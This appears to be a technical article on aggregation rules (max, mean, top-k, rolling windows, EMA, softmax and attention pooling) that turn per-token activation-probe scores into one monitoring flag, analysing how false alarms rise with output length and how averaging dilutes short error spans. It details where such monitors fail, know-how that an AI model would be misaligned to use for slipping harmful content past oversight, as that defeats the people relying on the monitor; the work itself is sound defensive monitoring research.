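# Maximum, mean and rolling-window rules for turning per-token probe scores into one flag for a long output

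## Per-token scores, thresholds and the rules that combine them

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and estimates whether a text has some property, such as containing a factual error or asking for help with a weapon. Developers like probes as monitors because the model already computes those numbers while processing the text, so the probe adds only one short calculation. The probe gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word). A monitor usually has to make one decision about the whole text, so some rule must combine hundreds or thousands of scores into a single number. Several rules are in use, and the choice among them affects how often the monitor raises a false alarm and how many short errors it misses.

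### From activations to token scores

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a vector of numbers, its activation (or hidden state), which depends on that token and everything before it. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the vector has 8,192 entries. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer's activations to see how well a straight boundary separates the classes there. They also described how to keep a probe's training from changing the model.

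A linear probe consists of a vector θ, with as many entries as the activation, and a constant b. Write hₜ for the activation at token t. The probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds b:

zₜ = θ·hₜ + b

This number is the token's logit, and it can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 4 becomes 0.98 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the token score sₜ, but a rule that averages scores can give different results depending on which one it uses.

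Two common ways to find θ are logistic regression and difference of means. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates labelled examples with the property from those without it. Difference of means sets θ to the vector from the average activation of one class to the average activation of the other. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use both and note that the two methods' raw scores have different zero points, so a threshold for one does not apply to the other. Some probes use a small neural network instead of a linear formula, and these can also produce one score per token.

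The designer must also choose which tokens to score. Bajwa and Poesio score only the part of a text in which the behaviour can appear. For sycophancy they score the assistant's reply alone, but for high-stakes situations they score every speaker's words, because any speaker can raise the stakes. In their high-stakes data they also drop the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns. These made up 53% of a training example's tokens and were the same in both classes, so they only diluted an average.

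### One number, one threshold

For a 2,000-token reply, the probe produces 2,000 scores, but the operator has to decide whether to stop the reply, send it to a human reviewer or pass it to a classifier that uses more compute. Usually, a combining rule reduces the scores to one number S, and the monitor flags the response if S exceeds a threshold τ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on monitoring its own models, applies the threshold to the probability after combining. Because the sigmoid function is strictly increasing, this is the same as comparing the combined logit with log(τ/(1 − τ)).

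The false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless or correct responses that the monitor flags at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of responses with the target property that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus the TPR. Because these rates count responses rather than tokens, a probe that is wrong on very few tokens can still raise false alarms on many responses if those tokens are spread over many texts. Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FPR. Researchers therefore often report the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%. They set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless test responses exceed it, then measure the share of harmful responses that exceed it.

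AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive response gets a higher combined score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It involves no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing rules whose scores lie on different scales. However, it can hide the failures that matter most to an operator. Suppose that 5% of harmless responses score above every harmful one, and that all harmful responses score above the other 95%. The AUROC is 0.95, but the TPR at 1% FPR is zero, because a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless responses lies above every harmful response. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use log-space AUROC in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science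 Blog. This variant plots the FPR on a logarithmic scale, and they compute it only between 0.1% and 10%.

### The rules

The table gives the combined score S for each rule, with n for the number of tokens and s₁ to sₙ for their scores.

| Rule | Combined score S | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | nothing |
| Max | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ | nothing |
| Last token | sₙ | nothing |
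| Top-k | the average of the k largest scores | k, a fixed number |
| Top fraction | as top-k, with k = ⌊r·n⌋ + 1 | the fraction r |
| Quantile | the score at rank ⌈q·n⌉, counting from the smallest | q, such as 0.95 |
| Max of rolling means | the largest average over any w consecutive scores | window length w |
| EMA, then maximum | the largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | α, between 0 and 1 |
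| Softmax pooling | Σₜ aₜ·sₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) | temperature φ |
| Attention pooling | Σₜ aₜ·sₜ, where aₜ = exp(u·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(u·hⱼ) | nothing by hand; training finds the vector u |

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, list six rules for combining per-token scores: mean, max, last token, max of rolling means, softmax and attention. They tuned the rolling window to 40 tokens and the softmax temperature to 5.

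The max rule flags a response as soon as any single token's score exceeds τ, because the largest score exceeds τ exactly when at least one score does. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm in the same way, as the score crossing the threshold at some step of a safe text, although its scores run in the opposite direction, with low values meaning danger. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) marks every token whose score exceeds a threshold, to show where the invented content is. If the two thresholds are equal, the max rule flags a response whenever at least one token is marked.

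Most of the other rules lie between max and mean. Top-k is the max rule when k = 1 and the mean rule when k = n, and a rolling window likewise gives the max at length 1 and the mean at length n. Softmax pooling gives larger weights to larger scores. As φ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the weight goes to the top score, and as φ grows, the weights even out into a plain average. The quantile rule equals the max rule at q = 1, but it never averages. It returns one of the existing scores, so the sizes of the scores above that rank don't affect it.

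Top-k with a fixed k and top fraction behave differently on long texts. With k fixed at 10, the rule averages the ten highest scores whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. The top-fraction formula in the table comes from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025). With that paper's r of 0.1, it averages 6 scores out of 50 and 501 out of 5,000. The number of tokens allowed to lie above a quantile also grows in proportion to the length.

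The max of rolling means depends on where the high scores occur, because a window's average is high only when several high scores are close together. Top-k and the quantile ignore position. A text shorter than w tokens has no full window, so an implementation needs a convention for that case. The exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window's sharp cutoff with weights that shrink gradually for older tokens. With α = 0.5, the current token has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the one before that 0.125, and the latest four tokens together carry about 94% of the weight. An EMA also needs less memory, since it stores one number instead of the last w scores.

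Attention pooling, unlike the other rules, uses two learned vectors, one (θ) for how suspicious a token is and one (u) for how much it should count. It needs the activations as well as the token scores, which are all the other rules need. If u is all zeros, every token has the same weight and the result is the mean. In its write-up of attention probes, the research group EleutherAI starts training with u at zero. It also adds a learned bias that depends on a token's position, and notes that the last-token rule is the special case in which this bias becomes infinite. Its probe can have several "heads", each with its own pair of vectors, and adds up their outputs.

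Some designs combine these rules. Kramár and colleagues compute an attention-weighted average inside windows of 10 tokens and keep the highest. They also propose MultiMax, which takes a separate maximum for each head and sums the results. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averages the logits in every window of 16 tokens and then averages the 8 highest windows, so that a single suspicious window cannot determine the result alone. This is meant to avoid flagging benign expert conversations in which one sensitive biological term raises a few scores.

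### Logits, probabilities and averaged activations

The max, last-token and quantile rules give the same flags whether the scores are logits or probabilities, because the sigmoid function preserves order and a threshold on one scale converts exactly to the other. Rules that average scores can give different flags on the two scales. One extreme token can raise a mean of logits by any amount, because logits have no upper limit, but it can add at most 1/n to the mean probability of a text with n tokens. A long stretch of tokens at −8 also lowers the mean logit far more than a stretch at −4 would, although both stretches have probabilities close to zero.

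Published descriptions of the EMA rule sometimes differ on whether to apply the sigmoid before averaging. Cunningham and colleagues apply the sigmoid to each token's score, then run the EMA over the probabilities. Kramár and colleagues cite them as the source of the rule and use the same α of 0.5, but define the EMA over the raw linear scores. Anyone reimplementing an "EMA probe" has to find out which version is meant, because the two can rank the same pair of texts in opposite orders, as the worked example below shows.

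A separate question is whether to combine the scores or the activations. One could average the activation vectors of all the tokens into a single vector h̄ and score that once. For a linear probe and the mean rule, the answer is the same either way:

(1/n) Σₜ (θ·hₜ + b) = θ·((1/n) Σₜ hₜ) + b = θ·h̄ + b

For a linear probe, the mean of the logits equals the logit of the mean activation. Mean pooling therefore gives the same number whether it averages the token scores, as Bajwa and Poesio describe it, or the activations, as Cunningham and colleagues do. This lets a developer train the probe on one averaged vector per text, which saves a lot of storage, and then apply the same θ to individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues train their EMA probe this way, as a mean probe, and use the moving average only at evaluation.

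The mean of a linear probe's per-token scores equals the probe's score on the mean activation. This identity fails for probabilities, because the sigmoid of an average is generally not the average of the sigmoids, and for probes that contain a nonlinear network. It also requires the same probe direction θ in both calculations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) refits its probe direction on the averaged activations, which gives a different probe from the one it fits on last tokens.

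"Max pooling" can mean keeping the largest token score, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, or building a new vector from the largest value of each activation entry across tokens, as in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Unlike the corresponding two ways of taking the mean, these can give different scores even for a linear probe. Take two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b = 0. The vector of largest entries is (1, 1). With θ = (1, 1), the highest token score is 1, but the pooled vector scores 2. With θ = (1, −1), the highest token score is again 1, but the pooled vector scores 0. The pooled vector combines entries from different tokens, so it may not resemble any single token's activation. Results for one kind of max pooling are therefore weak evidence about the other. The max rule in the table is the kind that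 works on scores.

### Twelve tokens by hand

In this invented example, two texts have 12 tokens each, and all tokens have a logit of −2 except those described here. In the spike text, token 6 comes from a harmless technical term and has a logit of 4. In the run text, tokens 6 to 9 form a false statement and each have a logit of 1. A good rule should score the run text higher.

The mean score is (4 − 22)/12 = −1.5 for the spike text and (4 − 16)/12 = −1.0 for the run text. With a window of four tokens, the highest window mean in the spike text is (4 − 6)/4 = −0.5, from the spike and three ordinary tokens. In the run text it is 1, from the window that exactly covers the run. The EMA with α = 0.5 has fallen to −1.94 by token 5 in both texts. It then rises to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1.94) = 1.03 at the spike, and through −0.47, 0.27 and 0.63 to 0.82 over the run.

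| Rule | Spike text | Run text | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 4.00 | 1.00 | spike |
| Mean of logits | −1.50 | −1.00 | run |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.19 | 0.32 | run |
| Last token | −2.00 | −2.00 | tie |
| Top-k, k = 4 | −0.50 | 1.00 | run |
| Top fraction, r = 0.1 (k = 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | tie |
| Quantile, q = 0.95 | 4.00 | 1.00 | spike |
| Quantile, q = 0.90 | −2.00 | 1.00 | run |
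| Max of rolling means, w = 4 | −0.50 | 1.00 | run |
| EMA of logits, α = 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.82 | spike |
| EMA of probabilities, α = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | run |
| Softmax pooling of logits, φ = 1 | 3.84 | 0.73 | spike |
| Softmax pooling of logits, φ = 5 | −0.61 | −0.57 | run |
| Attention pooling of logits | −0.82 | 0.36 | run |

Under the max rule, any threshold low enough to flag the run text (below 1) also flags the spike text. The rolling-window and top-4 rules leave a gap of 1.5 between the two scores, and a threshold of 0 separates the texts. The mean rule also puts the texts in the right order, but the gap is only 0.5 and both scores are below zero, so it needs its own threshold, because a threshold of 0 would flag neither text.

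Several rows depend heavily on the settings. With 12 scores, the 95th percentile is the maximum and the 90th is the second-highest score, which leaves out the spike. (Software that interpolates between ranks would give a 95th percentile of 0.70 for the spike text and 1.00 for the run text, reversing the order.) Softmax pooling is close to the max rule at a temperature of 1 and close to the mean at 5. The EMA ranks the spike text first on logits and second on probabilities, because the sigmoid function cuts the spike's advantage from 4 against 1 to 0.98 against 0.73. A slower average also changes the order. With α = 0.25, the EMA of logits is −0.14 for the spike text and 0.20 for the run text. The attention row assumes that u·hₜ is 2 at tokens 6 to 9 and 0 elsewhere in both texts. If training had produced a u that picked out only the technical term, the spike text could easily have come first.

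An extreme logit affects the mean logit much more than the mean probability. If the spike rises from 4 to 10, the spike text's mean logit rises to −1.0, the same as the run text's, while its mean probability rises only from 0.191 to 0.193.

Top-4 and the rolling window agree here only because the four high scores are adjacent. If those scores were at tokens 2, 5, 8 and 11, top-4 would still give 1.00, but the best window of four would contain only two of them and give −0.50, the same as for the spike text. Whether the lower window score is a fault depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Harmful intent may appear in scattered places across a reply, whereas a false statement usually occupies one run of consecutive tokens, called its error span.

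The labels in the example were also an assumption. If token 6 were a wrong year in an otherwise correct sentence, the spike would mark a real error, and the max rule would correctly rank that text first. Any rule gives a one-token error and a one-token false alarm the same result when their scores are the same, so the rules have to be compared on real texts, with probes that don't score every ordinary token at −2.

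The twelve-token example doesn't show the effect of length. Adding 12 more ordinary tokens to each text would halve the gap between the means, to 0.25, and leave the rolling-window scores unchanged. In a real text, the added tokens could also contain new spikes. For each rule, we therefore need to know how fast the false-positive rate rises at a fixed threshold as harmless responses get longer. We also need to know how much of an error's signal remains after averaging when the error takes up only a few tokens of a long answer.

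## Why false alarms grow with length under the maximum

The max rule flags a harmless response whenever any of its tokens scores above the threshold τ. A 5,000-token response has 25 times as many tokens that could cross τ as a 200-token one, so it is more likely to be flagged by mistake. How much the false-alarm rate rises with length depends on how often harmless tokens cross τ and on whether those crossings are concentrated in a few responses or spread over many.

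### The any-alarm formula

Let p be the probability that a single token of a harmless response scores above τ. Suppose for now that the scores are independent, so that one token's score carries no information about another's. Each token stays at or below τ with probability 1 − p, and all n tokens do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The response avoids a flag only in that case, so the false-positive rate is

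FPR(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even if only one harmless token in 1,000 crosses the threshold (p = 0.1%), the max rule would flag about 10% of harmless 100-token responses, 63% of 1,000-token responses and over 99.9% of 10,000-token responses. When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so the FPR depends almost entirely on np, the average number of crossings per response. An average of one crossing gives an FPR of 63%, whether from 1,000 tokens at 0.1% or from 10,000 tokens at 0.01%.

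Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the same formula as Proposition 1 and tabulates it for p = 5%. The false-positive rate is 22.6% with 5 chances of an alarm, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20. Gao studies monitors for AI agents, so these chances are several requests or repeated attempts within one task rather than tokens, and a false alarm affects the whole task. The formula works for any kind of repeated chance, including sentences. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter that checks a reply after each sentence, counts a safe reply as a false positive if any check flags it. The paper notes that this is stricter than checking the finished reply once.

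Two limits hold even if the scores are not independent. A response gets a flag at least as often as any one of its tokens crosses the threshold, so the FPR is at least p. It also can't exceed the sum of the tokens' separate probabilities, which is np:

p ≤ FPR(n) ≤ min(1, np)

Gao points out that both limits are attainable. With 1,000-token responses and p = 0.1%, the FPR is 0.1% if one response in 1,000 has every token above the threshold and the others have none. It is 100% if every response has exactly one token above the threshold. The per-token rate pooled over all responses is the same in both cases. If tokens were independent, the FPR would be 63%, so independence is not the worst case.

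Bovier proves in his lecture notes, *Extreme values of random processes*, that the number of independent scores above a high threshold approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. At 1,000 tokens, where the average is one crossing, 37% of responses have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. Requiring two tokens above the threshold would thus cut the false-positive rate at that length from 63% to 26%, but requiring a fixed number of crossings only delays the growth. At 10,000 tokens, the average is ten crossings, and the two-token rule would flag over 99.9% of responses.

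### From 200 tokens to 5,000

Suppose an operator chooses a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 200-token responses and then applies it to 5,000-token responses. A 5,000-token response is as long as 25 of the shorter ones. It avoids a flag only if all 25 stretches do, so

FPR(5,000) = 1 − 0.99^(5,000/200) = 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

Under the maximum rule, a single token above the threshold flags the whole output. If token scores are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate on 200-token outputs corresponds to a per-token rate of about 0.005%, or one crossing in every 19,900 tokens. The same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 39% at 10,000 tokens and over 99% at 100,000.

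This calculation assumes that the 25 stretches are independent of one another and that each behaves like a separate 200-token response. Scores within a stretch can be correlated in any way, because the 1% already includes that effect. If the stretches depend on one another in some unknown way, the bounds above put the FPR between 1% and 25%, so 22% is close to the upper limit. The second assumption is also uncertain, since an activation at token 4,000 depends on the 3,999 tokens before it. Only measurements on long inputs can show how far real probes depart from the prediction.

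The mean rule's false-positive rate often falls with length instead, because an average over more tokens is less noisy. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), on detecting AI-generated text, reports that a threshold on an averaged score, intended to give a 5% false-positive rate, gave a rate of 29.4% on texts of length 10.

### How the largest score grows

The formula describes how often the largest score crosses a fixed threshold. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with maxima, describes how large that score tends to be. If the n scores are Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their expected maximum satisfies

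E[max] ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes that this bound does not require independent scores. *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) gives the last steps of a short proof for σ = 1. For any λ > 0, the expected maximum is at most (ln n)/λ + λ/2. Choosing λ = √(2 ln n) minimizes this expression and gives the bound √(2 ln n). For independent scores, the ratio of the expected maximum to the bound slowly approaches 1 as n grows. In a simulation in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, the largest of 4,096 scores averaged about 3.63 standard deviations, while the bound is 4.08.

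This growth is slow. Between 200 and 5,000 tokens, the expected maximum of independent Gaussian scores rises from about 2.7 standard deviations to about 3.7. The false-positive rate (FPR) can still rise from 1% to 22% because the maximum varies little between responses. Bovier shows that its spread over n tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln n). The threshold that gives a 1% FPR at 200 tokens is 3.89 standard deviations, far above the typical maximum at that length. At 5,000 tokens, the typical maximum is only about 0.2 standard deviations below that threshold, so many more responses cross it.

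Some distributions have heavier tails than the Gaussian, so very large values are more common. Bovier shows that the maximum of n exponential scores grows like ln n, and that the maximum of n Pareto scores, whose probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), grows like a power of n, "much faster than in the Gaussian or exponential situation". The table gives the threshold, in standard deviations above the mean, that would produce a 1% FPR at each length for independent scores.

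| Distribution of token scores | The maximum grows like | Threshold at 200 tokens | Threshold at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | √(2 ln n) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Exponential | ln n | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | n^(1/3) | 29.6 | 89.8 |

The any-alarm formula also holds for heavy-tailed scores, so for the same p, the FPR grows with length in the same way for all three distributions. The distributions differ in how high the threshold must be to keep the FPR fixed, and so in how far a real error must stand out to cross it. Going from 200 to 5,000 tokens raises the threshold by only 0.7 standard deviations for Gaussian scores but by 60 for the Pareto scores. With the Pareto scores, an error that was easy to detect in a short answer could fall well below the new threshold.

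If scores have heavy tails, a threshold set by assuming they are Gaussian can also flag far too many harmless responses. A threshold of four standard deviations above the mean would flag about 3% of harmless 1,000-token responses if the scores were Gaussian, and 99.9% if they were exponential. Converting the logits to probabilities does not help, because the max rule gives the same flags on either scale.

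### Correlated neighbours and the effective number of tokens

The scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, because their activations depend on almost the same preceding text. Some designs deliberately strengthen this correlation. *Kelp* (2025) describes a safeguard that checks each token as the model writes it, so that "a single false positive halts the response". Its training procedure penalises differences between neighbouring tokens' logits, which encourages long flat stretches. When comparing probes token by token, He et al. smooth the logits with an exponential moving average (EMA) that gives the current token a weight of 0.1. Even if the raw logits were independent, smoothed logits one token apart would have a correlation of 0.9, and those ten tokens apart about 0.35.

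Correlated scores tend to cross the threshold together. The effective number of independent tokens, n_eff, is the number of independent scores that would give the same false-positive rate:

FPR(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff

As a simple case, suppose that a 1,000-token response consists of 100 independent blocks of ten tokens, and that all ten tokens in a block have the same score. Each token still has a 0.1% probability of crossing the threshold, but there are only 100 independent chances, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, instead of 63%.

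Responses average one crossing each in both cases. The maximum rule flags 63% of responses when tokens are independent, with about 1.6 crossings per flagged response, and 9.5% when crossings come in blocks, with about 10.5 per flagged response. The table compares these cases with the two limits, for p = 0.1%.

| Tokens | Lower limit | Blocks of ten | Independent tokens | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
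| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The block case takes ten times as many tokens as the independent case to reach the same FPR. At 10,000 tokens, its FPR equals that of independent tokens at 1,000.

Extreme value theory has a more general version of this factor, called the extremal index θ. Leadbetter (1982), in *Extremes and local dependence in stationary sequences*, shows that crossings of a high level can cluster in sequences whose statistical behaviour stays the same along their length, and he relates the degree of clustering to θ. Berghaus and Bücher, in *Weak Convergence of a Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator for the Extremal Index*, describe θ as the reciprocal of the expected cluster size. The effective number of tokens is then approximately θn. In the block example, θ is 1/10. Because θ doesn't change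 with n, local correlation slows the growth of false alarms by a constant factor, but the rate still approaches 100% on very long texts.

The correlation between neighbouring scores does not determine θ by itself. Independent scores have θ = 1, but *Extremes of Stationary Processes* warns that θ = 1 does not imply independence. Gaussian scores whose correlation fades quickly enough with distance also have θ = 1, so their crossings of extremely high thresholds almost always occur singly. At practical thresholds, the crossings still cluster somewhat. If neighbouring Gaussian scores have a correlation of 0.9, the token after a crossing also crosses about 35% of the time at a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations, and about 28% of the time at 4.6. Correlation therefore lowers n_eff less as the threshold rises. For a real monitor, n_eff should be estimated by counting clusters of crossings at the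 threshold in use, because the correlation over all tokens could suggest a much larger reduction than there is.

Dependence that extends across a whole response can instead make the FPR level off as length grows. Suppose 10% of harmless responses are on subjects that raise the probe's scores. Each token in those responses independently crosses the threshold with probability 1%, and no token in the other 90% does. The overall per-token rate is still 0.1%. The max rule flags 6.3% of 100-token responses and 10% of 1,000-token responses, and the rate stays at 10% for longer ones. The 200-to-5,000 calculation would overestimate the FPR here, because the 25 stretches of a long response all share its subject.

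### Harmless passages that resemble the target

Random noise in the probe's scores could account for all the crossings discussed so far. Longer texts also raise more false alarms because they contain more passages that resemble what the probe is meant to detect. A long article on pharmacology is more likely than a short one to mention a lethal dose, and a long history of a war is more likely to explain how a weapon worked. The probe gives such a passage a high score because it has detected a feature that harmful texts share, so it would probably do the same in another context.

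There is some evidence that probes and similar monitors react to such surface features. In the example conversations that He and colleagues examine, the baseline probes weight technical terms from the sensitive field heavily, which leads to false positives. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming safeguards on 300 responses in which human annotators marked the unsafe tokens. Two safeguards trained with token-level labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop a response before the first unsafe token, which is consistent with over-triggering on keywords, according to the paper. These responses were chosen for having unsafe spans that are easy to locate, so the comparison shows that the alarms came too early but does not measure how often harmless responses trigger them.

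Noise and look-alike passages can make the FPR grow with length in the same way. If one 200-token stretch in 100 contains a look-alike passage, and the stretches are independent, 22% of 5,000-token responses contain at least one. A plot of the FPR against length therefore cannot distinguish the two causes, but examining the flagged tokens can help. Noise tends to raise the scores of isolated tokens or short clusters at arbitrary places, whereas a look-alike passage often raises the scores of a run of related tokens, and the flagged passages share a subject.

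The two causes also respond differently to a higher threshold. If the noise is Gaussian, a small increase removes most of the crossings it causes. But if look-alike passages score as high as harmful ones, any threshold that excludes them also misses harmful passages. Averaging over a window of tokens has the same limitation, because it reduces isolated spikes far more than sustained runs of high scores.

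### Why AUROC at one length misses the problem

AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it can stay high even as the false positive rate at a fixed threshold grows with length. Suppose that harmless tokens have independent Gaussian scores and that every harmful response also contains one token that scores 5 standard deviations above the mean. With the threshold at 3.89 standard deviations, the false positive rate of the max rule rises from 1% at 200 tokens to 22% at 5,000. The rule's AUROC stays above 0.998 at both lengths, because even a 5,000-token harmless response rarely contains a score above 5 standard deviations.

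Tests on texts of a single length also can't show how the FPR will change with length, even if they report it at a threshold. Two probes could have the same AUROC and the same 1% FPR on 200-token responses. If the first probe's false alarms all come from the 1% of responses that deal with one subject, its FPR could stay at 1% on longer texts. If the second probe's false alarms can occur anywhere, its FPR would be about 22% at 5,000 tokens. Gao similarly notes that monitors with the same AUROC and the same FPR per individual chance of an alarm can have different false-alarm rates per task, and that more data of the same kind does not resolve the difference.

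Mixing lengths in the test set can also inflate AUROC if length is related to the label. Under the max rule, longer texts get higher scores on average even if the probe outputs independent noise. Suppose every harmful response has 5,000 tokens and every harmless one has 200. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless response, the highest of the 5,200 scores is equally likely to be at any token, so it belongs to the harmful response with probability 5,000/5,200. This gives the noise probe an AUROC of 0.96.

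De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, used a real dataset to study responses in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches a limit of 4,096 tokens. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the limit achieved an almost perfect AUROC. To separate the effect of length from the quality of the probe, an evaluation has to compare harmful and harmless responses of similar length and report the FPR for each length at one fixed threshold.

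## How averaging dilutes short error spans, and what a window recovers

The mean rule has the opposite weakness to the max rule. It can miss a short error in a long response, because every extra ordinary token makes the error's high scores a smaller part of the average. A simple model shows how quickly this happens as the response grows, and how much of the signal an average over a short window keeps.

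### One raised span in a noisy response

Suppose that a response has n tokens with independent Gaussian scores, all with standard deviation s. The mean score is 0 for ordinary tokens and m for an error span of k consecutive tokens. We can compare rules by their separation, which is the amount by which the error raises the combined score, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score in error-free responses. If the combined score is Gaussian, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the error-free average. A separation of 2.33 then gives a 50% chance of detection, and a separation of 4 gives 95%.

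Under the mean rule, the span adds km to the sum of the scores, so it raises the average by km/n. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of s/√n. The separation is therefore

(km/n) / (s/√n) = km / (s√n)

For a given error, making the response four times as long halves the separation, so the span has to grow in proportion to √n to keep the same chance of detection. If m = 2s, a 50% chance of detection at 1% FPR requires a span of about 12 tokens in a 100-token response, 37 in a 1,000-token response and 117 in a 10,000-token response.

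The max rule doesn't dilute the span's scores, but a token in the span has to score higher than almost all the noise in the response. The largest of n ordinary scores is close to s√(2 ln n), so a single raised token stands out reliably only when m/s approaches √(2 ln n), which is 3.0 at 100 tokens, 3.7 at 1,000 and 4.3 at 10,000. A somewhat smaller m is enough for a longer span, because each of its tokens has its own chance of crossing the threshold.

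A window that exactly covers the span has an average of m, and the noise in that average has a standard deviation of s/√k. Its separation is

m√k / s

The length of the response doesn't appear in this formula. The matched window's separation is √(n/k) times the mean rule's, so it is ten times as large for a ten-token span in a 1,000-token response.

The error could be anywhere in the output, so the monitor has to search all n − k + 1 windows and keep the highest average. The threshold must then be high enough that none of about n ordinary windows is likely to cross it. At 1,000 tokens, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.26 standard deviations of the window average. The threshold rises slowly with length, reaching 4.75 at 10,000 tokens.

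Statisticians call the highest standardised window total a scan statistic. Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo (2005), in *Near-Optimal Detection of Geometric Objects by Fast Multiscale Methods*, build detectors for shapes hidden in noisy data, such as a line segment of unknown length and position in an image, and look for the signal strength below which no method can succeed. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, gives their result for a run of k raised scores. The scan can detect an increase of about s√(2 ln n / k), which is the increase the max rule needs to detect a single token, divided by √k.

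### Detection rates for three rules

The table shows how often each rule flags a response with one error span when m = 2s and the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate at that length.

| Span | Rule | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | Mean | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 tokens | Max | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 tokens | Matched 5-token window | 78% | 58% | 39% |
| 10 tokens | Mean | 37% | 5% | 2% |
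| 10 tokens | Max | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| 10 tokens | Matched 10-token window | over 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 20 tokens | Mean | 95% | 14% | 3% |
| 20 tokens | Max | 59% | 22% | 7% |
| 20 tokens | Matched 20-token window | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The max figures include responses in which an ordinary token happens to cross the threshold, which adds about one percentage point for the longest responses. The window figures are lower bounds because they divide the 1% equally among all the windows, as if overlapping windows never crossed together, and count a detection only when the window exactly on the span crosses the threshold.

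The mean and max rules are about equally good at detecting a ten-token error in a 100-token response. The max rule is better in longer responses, but at 10,000 tokens both rules detect the error only slightly more often than they flag an error-free response. The rolling-window rule keeps most of its power because its separation stays at 6.3 while its threshold rises only from 3.7 at 100 tokens to 4.8 at 10,000.

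For a 50% chance of detecting a ten-token error in a 1,000-token response, m must be at most 1.35s with the window, 2.8s with the max rule and 7.4s with the mean rule. The window's advantage over the max rule is a factor of about 2, less than the √10 ≈ 3.2 in the formulas, because any one of the span's ten tokens can trigger the max rule.

False alarms still grow with length under a window rule, because at a fixed threshold each new stretch of harmless text adds windows that could cross it. If a ten-token window rule flags 1% of harmless 200-token responses, it would flag about 23% of 5,000-token ones, nearly the same as the 22% for the max rule. But with a window, an operator can raise the threshold for long responses and still detect most errors. To keep the false-alarm rate constant between 100 and 10,000 tokens, the ten-token window's threshold has to rise only from about 1.2 to 1.5 in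 units of s, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for the max rule.

### Correlated noise makes windows less useful

Averaging ten scores divides the noise by √10 only if the scores are independent. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, scores two tokens apart 0.25, and so on, the standard deviation of a ten-token average is 0.51s instead of 0.32s, and the matched window's separation falls from 6.3 to 3.9. With the same conservative threshold as before, the window's detection rate at 1,000 tokens falls from 98% to 37%. The max rule changes much less because it doesn't average scores.

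If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, the window's average has a standard deviation of 0.85s. The separation is then only 2.3, compared with 2.0 for one token, so the window adds little. Smoothing the scores beforehand, as He and colleagues do, can produce correlations of this size, and it already removes much of the noise that a short window could remove. Developers should therefore estimate a window's benefit by measuring how the probe's scores on ordinary text vary together, rather than assume a gain of √w.

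### How long error spans are

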